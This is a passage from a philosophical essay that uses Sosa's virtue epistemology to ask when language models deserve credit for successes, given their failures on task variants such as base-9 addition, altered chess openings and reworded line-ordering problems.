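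In "Vicious Minds" (2014), Lauren Olin and John Doris used such findings to pose a dilemma. If we describe a competence broadly, as an ability to judge whether statements are true, people are too easily swayed to have it. If we describe it narrowly enough for people to be reliable, it may be too slight to explain why knowledge is an achievement. For example, open-mindedness seems to be an intellectual virtue, but open-mindedness towards friends while in a good mood hardly seems to be one.

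GPT-4 seems to face the same dilemma, because it lacks a general competence for addition and has at best a narrower one for addition in base 10. Some of the main replies in defense of people work better for GPT-4 than others.

Some philosophers reply that people's mental shortcuts are more reliable than situationists claim, especially when careful thinking can interrupt them. This is partly true of language models too. A model's expectations about text are usually right for ordinary messages, and the small reasoning models that reopened their base-7 sums with "Okay" often caught their own errors. But careful thinking can correct a shortcut only if the model detects that the shortcut is failing, which o1 did not do with the drifting boat.

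Others advise people to concentrate on avoiding intellectual vices, partly by watching for their own biases. This advice could improve a model's future answers, but it gives no reason to trust the answers the model has already produced.

A third reply is that knowing depends partly on the environment. Pritchard has argued that someone in good surroundings can know more with less effort, and Alfano and Gus Skorburg suggest organising information so that simple shortcuts work better. This applies easily to models given tools or worked examples. The drawback is that some of the credit then goes to whoever supplied them.

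John Turri argues that knowledge doesn't require reliability, because other achievements don't. A good baseball hitter fails more often than he succeeds, but we still credit him with his hits. In Turri's experiments, about 80% of participants said that someone knew something from sight or memory, whether that person was right 90% of the time or only 10%. On this view, even GPT-3.5 could deserve credit for its few correct answers in base 9, but only if they came from an ability to add, which is harder to establish when the score is low.

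Sosa's distinction between inner and complete competence provides another reply. A bad mood could put someone in poor shape without removing her competence to judge, just as bad light leaves good eyesight intact. But moods and hard-to-read print are part of ordinary life, so a community that cares about judgement in ordinary conditions can't easily exclude them. Sosa can answer that competences need not be infallible, and that a person may still be reliable enough if print quality changes only a few of her judgements. How well this answer works depends on how large the effects are.

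Switching to base 9 had a very large effect on GPT-4's performance, too large to dismiss as occasional error, so GPT-4 does not have a general competence for addition. Its competence at base-10 addition is still not trivial. Open-mindedness towards friends while in a good mood covers few people and few occasions, but base-10 addition, though limited to one base, covers an unlimited number of new sums, including everyday ones such as adding up a grocery bill.

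## What the cases share, and when a failure cancels credit

In all the experiments, a model did well on a familiar task and badly after one change. The cause of the failure differed from case to case, and it matters more than the size of the drop when judging how much credit the earlier successes deserve. GPT-4's failures in base 9 leave it with a narrower competence that is still useful, while other failures leave more or less competence intact.

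| Case | What changed | What stayed fixed | Likeliest fault | What the original success keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 sums, GPT-4 | The number base | The column procedure | Seat: the skill was for base 10 | Credit for base-10 addition, not for addition in general |
| Base-7 sums, small reasoning models | The number base | The column procedure | Shape: they rarely checked their steps | All its credit |
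| Chess openings, GPT-4 | Where eight pieces start | How the pieces move | Seat: no working grasp of the rules away from the normal start | At most, credit for judging openings from the normal start |
| Ciphers, GPT-4 | How probable the message was | The shift and the rule | Wrong competence named, in part: GPT-4 was also guessing likely text | Full credit for recovering the message, partial credit for decoding |
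| Letter analogies, GPT-4 | The order of the alphabet | The kind of relation to find | Auxiliary ability: placing letters in an unfamiliar order | Most of its credit for analogy |
| Legs in pictures, five models | One extra leg | The question | Wrong competence named: recall, not counting | Credit for recall, none for counting |
| The drifting boat, o1 | One word | The rest of the problem | Seat of a second-order competence: judging whether a method fits | Credit for applying the method, not for choosing it |
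| One spatial puzzle, 15 of 18 models | Surface details | The logic and the difficulty | Situation: something in that one prompt | All its credit |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. Sixteen worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's score in base 9, so shape probably contributed to that failure. Nobody tried worked examples on the swapped chess openings. The entry for the five-legged animals is the best supported, because nearly all the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

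### The tutor's student

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticise arguments that use brittle performance to deny that language models have minds, but they also give a good example for the defeat view. A student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor then learns that she scores at chance on tests set by other instructors, and wonders whether she cheated or memorised questions he kept reusing. It would be strange for him to conclude instead that she is competent at arithmetic when he sets the test.

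They call this kind of reasoning the robustness strategy. If a model has some capability, it should do well on every type of task for which that capability is enough. It fails at one such task. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capability, which no longer best explains its successes. This conclusion only lowers our confidence, and it doesn't mention credit. To reach a verdict about credit, a defender of the defeat view needs a longer argument:

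1. A success manifests a competence only if the model has that competence.
2. If the model has the competence, it will usually succeed at the variant, provided that its shape and situation are suitable.
3. Its shape and situation were suitable.
4. It tried the variant and usually failed.
5. So it lacks the competence, and its earlier successes did not manifest it.
6. A success that does not manifest that competence earns no credit.
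7. So its earlier successes earn no credit.

Step 5 follows from premises 1 to 4, and step 7 follows from steps 5 and 6. Sosa would accept premise 1, since he holds that a success can't manifest a competence that isn't there. The other premises are all open to doubt.

### Does the competence cover the variant?

Premise 2 is plausible for GPT-4 if the competence is addition, but false if it is base-10 addition. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem, which is close to the generality problem in epistemology. They illustrate it with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, however well it tracks facts. But if belief requires only choosing behaviour according to context, a chess computer has beliefs. Similarly, one has to decide whether handling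 any base is part of addition or just something that people who can add can usually do.

A variant may also require an ability that the original task didn't. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, propose identifying such cases by asking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it lies elsewhere, the variant has imposed an extra demand, and failing to meet that demand is weak evidence that the system lacks the competence. They apply this test to the shuffled alphabet and side with the view that counting was an extra demand there. They note that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but can look back at the printed alphabet, which makes the demand easier to meet.

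Their criterion gives a sensible result for Gemma-2, the small model that added in base 10 and then tried to correct the answer for base 8. The base-10 adder worked and the correction failed, so the failure does not count against the adder.

The criterion gives a stranger result for the five-legged dog. If recall produced the right answers for ordinary dogs and the fault lay in counting, then counting was an extra demand, even though the question asked the model to count. The criterion preserves credit for whichever competence produced the successes, which may not be the one the tester had in mind. It therefore can't be used to defend a claim that the model was counting.

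### Were the conditions suitable?

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers readily look for hidden reasons behind a model's successes but seldom behind its failures. They describe two more ways a competent model can fail, and both are relevant to premise 3.

A model may fail because it had too little computation. Users of one experimental model can choose how many times it repeats an internal step before it answers. The model was given a sentence about someone who had to buy larger jars for homemade lamps because the *blank* were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. Its weights were the same throughout, so the early error is a clear case of poor shape.

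Unequal help can similarly distort a comparison between models and people. In one experiment, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models matched or beat people.

A model may also have a general method for a task and still fail because a competing mechanism interferes with it. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Some networks developed a general method but still held memorised answers, which kept causing errors on new sums until later training removed the memorised answers.

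Interference is harder to excuse on Sosa's account than a shortage of computation. A sleepy driver recovers after a night's rest, but memorised answers are stored in the weights and are present in every conversation. They therefore belong to the seat, and they make the network's competence less reliable than its general method alone would be. When that method produces a correct answer, the answer still manifests that method. The network should keep the credit for a correct sum even though its memory might have interfered, just as Sosa's archer keeps the credit for a hit that a gust might have spoiled.

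Premise 3 is therefore weak wherever a modest change in conditions restores much of the lost performance, as in base 7 and base 8. It is stronger for the altered pictures, where telling the models to rely only on what they could see hardly helped.

### Did the model try?

A person who isn't trying to add hasn't failed at addition when she gets a sum wrong. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin build this idea into their definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which, reliably, if the model's output is best explained as directed at the task, the model succeeds at it. They identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and count the prompt and the sampling method among the background conditions. This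 division is nearly the same as the one Sosa draws between seat and everything else.

"Tried" is in scare quotes because Harding and Sharadin don't assume that models have intentions. Under their behavioural test, an output counts as directed at a task if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which happens to be the sum. If the user changes 23 to 24, the output will still be 57, so the model wasn't adding. The test needs a small repair to require that the change alter the right answer, since a perfect adder would also give 57 for 24 + 33.

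For the altered pictures, the test supports the defeat view. Adding a leg changes the right answer, but most of the models' answers were still "four", so those answers weren't attempts to count the legs. The right answers to ordinary pictures probably weren't either.

The same test weakens premise 4 elsewhere. Most of Gemma-2's wrong answers in base 8 were the base-10 sums. An answer that doesn't change when the base does isn't directed at adding in base 8, so Harding and Sharadin's procedure would exclude it as a non-attempt. They warn that a model that "tries" only on a few easy questions could look very capable once the tester has discarded the rest, and they advise caution about any capability that shows up in such a narrow range of attempts.

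Harding and Sharadin's definition also allows any set of background conditions. If GPT-4's score after sixteen worked examples is reliable enough, then by this definition it could add in base 9 all along. They suggest that worked examples work partly by getting a model to try the intended task. This fits base 8, where one example was nearly enough, better than base 9, where the score rose slowly as examples were added. Sosa is stricter, because he requires conditions that a community regards as suitable, and a community might reasonably expect anything that can add to do so without sixteen examples.

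### Credit for something else

An example from Harding and Sharadin shows what is wrong with premise 6. Kevin reliably sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he has seen all these vases before and memorised which are which. His record is no evidence that he can detect forgeries in general. Yet an auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has memorised could sensibly employ him, and Harding and Sharadin are willing to say that Kevin has an ability specific to that setting.

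The auctioneer wants to know whether to rely on Kevin, and an ability limited to the saleroom is all she needs. Credit also depends on how he gets his verdicts right. His correct verdicts come from his memory for vases, so on Sosa's account they manifest that memory. Kevin therefore deserves credit for his memory but not for skill at judging glaze or brushwork, even if we restrict the description to "forgery detection in this saleroom".

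So premise 6 is false as stated. A success that doesn't manifest one competence may still manifest another. It deserves no credit only when no competence explains it, as when a program that picks every word at random happens to produce a correct sum. None of the models' scores on the familiar tasks looks like luck of that kind. Even if GPT-4's score on ordinary chess openings reflects only a good memory for openings, the model deserves credit for remembering them.

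The argument up to step 5 can hold despite this objection. That part cancels credit for a particular competence only when the variant requires that competence and the model attempted the variant in suitable conditions.

### The defeat view at its best

Grzankowski and colleagues have other replies to the robustness strategy. One is that a failure may have an innocent explanation. Models miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they read the word as tokens, not letters, so the trouble resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. Another reply is that people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Models make a related mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy, calling him "my son". The expected answer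 is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but some models gave that answer even when the riddle was rewritten so that the mother died instead of the father. We don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't tell him from Noah, and Grzankowski and colleagues urge similar restraint about models.

A defender of the defeat view can accept all of this. The person who answers "two" can tell Moses from Noah, but she didn't use that ability when she answered. If the question had named Noah, she would very likely have said "two" in the same way, without checking the name. That answer would have been right and would have manifested her memory of the story, but not any care over who built the ark. The human example therefore supports a modest form of defeat, which concerns how someone produced an answer and leaves open what else she can do.

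In this form of the defeat view, a model loses credit for a competence when another method would produce the same successes and also predicts the particular errors on the variant, provided the model had a fair chance to use the competence if it had it. The other method then explains both the successes that the competence was meant to explain and the errors. The five-legged animals fit this description closely, but the swapped chess openings fit it less well because GPT-4's errors there don't clearly indicate any one method.

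Consistent errors can reveal a competence. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a system's representations explain its consistent failures as well as its consistent successes. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost in the same way each time, but she still has a map. Gemma-2's errors in base 8 were similar. Many were the correct sums in base 10, and a store of memorized base-8 answers would not have produced so many of them.

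The defeat view still needs a standard for how different a variant must be. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a slightly altered problem may be so close to one in the training data that success on it proves little. They also observe that people's performance depends heavily on what they have seen before, and that there is no agreed threshold for novelty. This uncertainty makes success on a variant harder to interpret, but it does little to excuse failure, since a familiar variant should be easier.

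### A standard for the whole family

Instead of a single variant, one could demand success on all of them. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set the strictest standard of this kind. They define a competence by a family of problems that one rule governs, and they require correct answers to every problem in every equivalent wording. If C₀ is 1 when the model answers the original wording correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and C₁ to C_K do the same for the rewordings, then each problem in the family must satisfy

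C₀ = C₁ = … = C_K = 1.

They tested this with questions about people standing in a line. In each prompt, they listed the people's names and compared each neighbouring pair, in shuffled order, then asked whether the person at one end stood in front of the person at the other. In a second version, they reworded some of the comparisons, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". The table gives GPT-5.4's percentage accuracy on the original and reworded prompts.

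| Reasoning effort | Up to 1,024 names, original | Up to 1,024 names, reworded | 2,048 names, original | 2,048 names, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

At high effort GPT-5.4 was almost perfect up to 1,024 names. With 2,048 names, its answers to the two wordings agreed in only 67% of pairs, so exactly one of the two was right in the other 33%. Its average accuracy over both wordings was 79.5%, which means that it got both right in about

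79.5 − 33/2 = 63%

of pairs. By Jiang and Zhai's standard it lacks the competence.

Besides length, the position of the reworded comparisons could also have caused errors. They all came from one end of the line in problems with up to 1,024 names, but were scattered along it at random in problems with 2,048. When Jiang and Zhai scattered them in the shorter problems too, GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning fell from 82.6% to 74.9% on the rewordings. The fall from 99.9% to 94.0% on the original wording is better evidence that length itself causes errors.

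The test also allows a shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The person at the front of the line appears in only one comparison, which puts her ahead of someone, so a model can answer without following the line. In their sample prompt, one of the seven comparisons seems to be reversed, so the prompt doesn't establish whether Heather stands in front of Michelle. The shortcut still gives the intended answer, "yes". A model could therefore get a perfect score on this family without working out the order.

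No finite agent could meet the standard over the whole family, because lines can be any length and any memory eventually runs out. Even with unlimited memory, an agent that occasionally slipped would fail. Jiang and Zhai don't expect anyone to pass in full, and say that a finite test can expose failures but never certify success. They also warn against inferring from a failure that a model has no useful reasoning ability.

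Even so, "competence" is an odd name for what they measure. They take the word from Chomsky, whose distinction between competence and performance excuses slips, but their measure counts every slip as a lack of competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". Critics may require near-perfect accuracy before they credit a model with a competence, but ignore mistakes when they credit people with it.

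Sosa's account of intellectual virtue allows for some failures. Siscoe, in *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, quotes Sosa's 1991 definition of an intellectual virtue as a competence by which one "would mostly attain the truth" in a certain field and in certain conditions. Siscoe doubts that dispositions can play the role epistemologists want them to, but his example of a concrete block supports this tolerance of failure. A sturdy block isn't fragile just because it breaks when dropped on one corner in a particular way.

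Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, reaches a similar view of machines by applying Sosa's seat, shape and situation to them. He argues that a narrow AI system can have a complete competence within its limited domain. He thinks it lacks the ability to assess that competence and won't gain it by getting better within the domain. He also suggests counting reliable training data as part of a language model's situation. That seems misplaced, because training ends before the model answers, and its effects are in the weights. But his main point holds. Competence over a limited range is enough for credit within that range, so GPT-5.4's errors with 2,048 names don't reduce the credit it deserves for its answers about eight.

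Requiring a model to succeed across equivalent wordings is more useful than requiring it to succeed at unlimited length. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original prompts and 72% on the reworded ones, but in about a third of pairs it got exactly one of the two right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when "in front of" and "behind" became "left" and "right", and it answered "yes" to 78% of the original left-right prompts although half the correct answers were "no". Some of its correct answers on those prompts probably came from a bias toward "yes" rather than from a grasp of the order.

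### Two kinds of evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much a failed variant should change our minds. Suppose a model answers familiar problems correctly using either a general procedure that works in all conditions, a narrow procedure that works only in the default condition, or a lookup table of stored answers. These three hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The model then fails a variant, but passes a test of default-condition problems that it can't have seen before. We use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each result, assuming that the two results are independent once we know which hypothesis is true.

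| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of failing the variant | After the failure | Chance of passing fresh items | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Narrow procedure | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Lookup | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

For the general procedure, the product is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The other two products are 0.32 and 0.27, so the total is 0.62, and the general procedure's share is 0.03 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.05.

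The failure nearly rules out a general procedure, but it hardly helps us choose between a narrow procedure and a lookup table, because both would probably fail. A general procedure and a narrow one would both almost certainly pass the fresh items, so passing them is little evidence about generality, but it favours a narrow procedure over lookup by nearly five to one.

How these results affect credit depends on the kind of competence in question. The probability that the model follows some procedure starts at 0.70, falls to 0.56 after the failed variant, and rises to 0.86 after the fresh items. Someone who stopped at the variant would have some reason to doubt that the model calculates at all, and the fresh items would remove most of that doubt. They would not restore the case for a general competence, which the failed variant weakened.

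Poor conditions would weaken the first result considerably, in line with premise 3. If the model had so little reasoning budget that even a general procedure had a 0.6 chance of failing, the probability of a general procedure would fall only from 0.30 to 0.23 after the failure, and would be 0.33 after both results.

GPT-4's addition resembles the example, with base 9 as the variant and four-digit sums in base 10 as the fresh items.

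### Testing range and testing manifestation

Changing a default condition, making the input longer, or making the task rarer mainly tests how far a model's successes extend. A failure on such a test can leave the source of the earlier successes quite uncertain.

To find out which competence a success manifests, a tester needs cases where the possible methods give different results. Fresh default items separate calculation from stored answers, but separating counting from recall takes an altered item such as the dog with five legs. Equivalent wordings can expose a preference for "yes" or for a familiar phrase. Researchers with access to the weights can also intervene directly, as Ye and colleagues did when they switched off Gemma-2's correction and the model gave ordinary sums again. Yetman similarly holds that any claim about what a model represents requires the internal state to play a causal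 role in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Comprehension checks, worked examples and larger reasoning budgets have a different use. They help to establish whether a failure is evidence of anything.

The five-legged dog tests both range and manifestation, because the wrong answers show which method the model used. The swapped chess openings mostly test range. To learn what GPT-4's correct verdicts in ordinary chess manifested, one would need to test it on openings from the normal starting position that almost nobody plays, half of them illegal in ways that can be detected only by working out the position. A model that relied on remembered openings would do badly on these, while one that tracked the pieces would do about as well as before.
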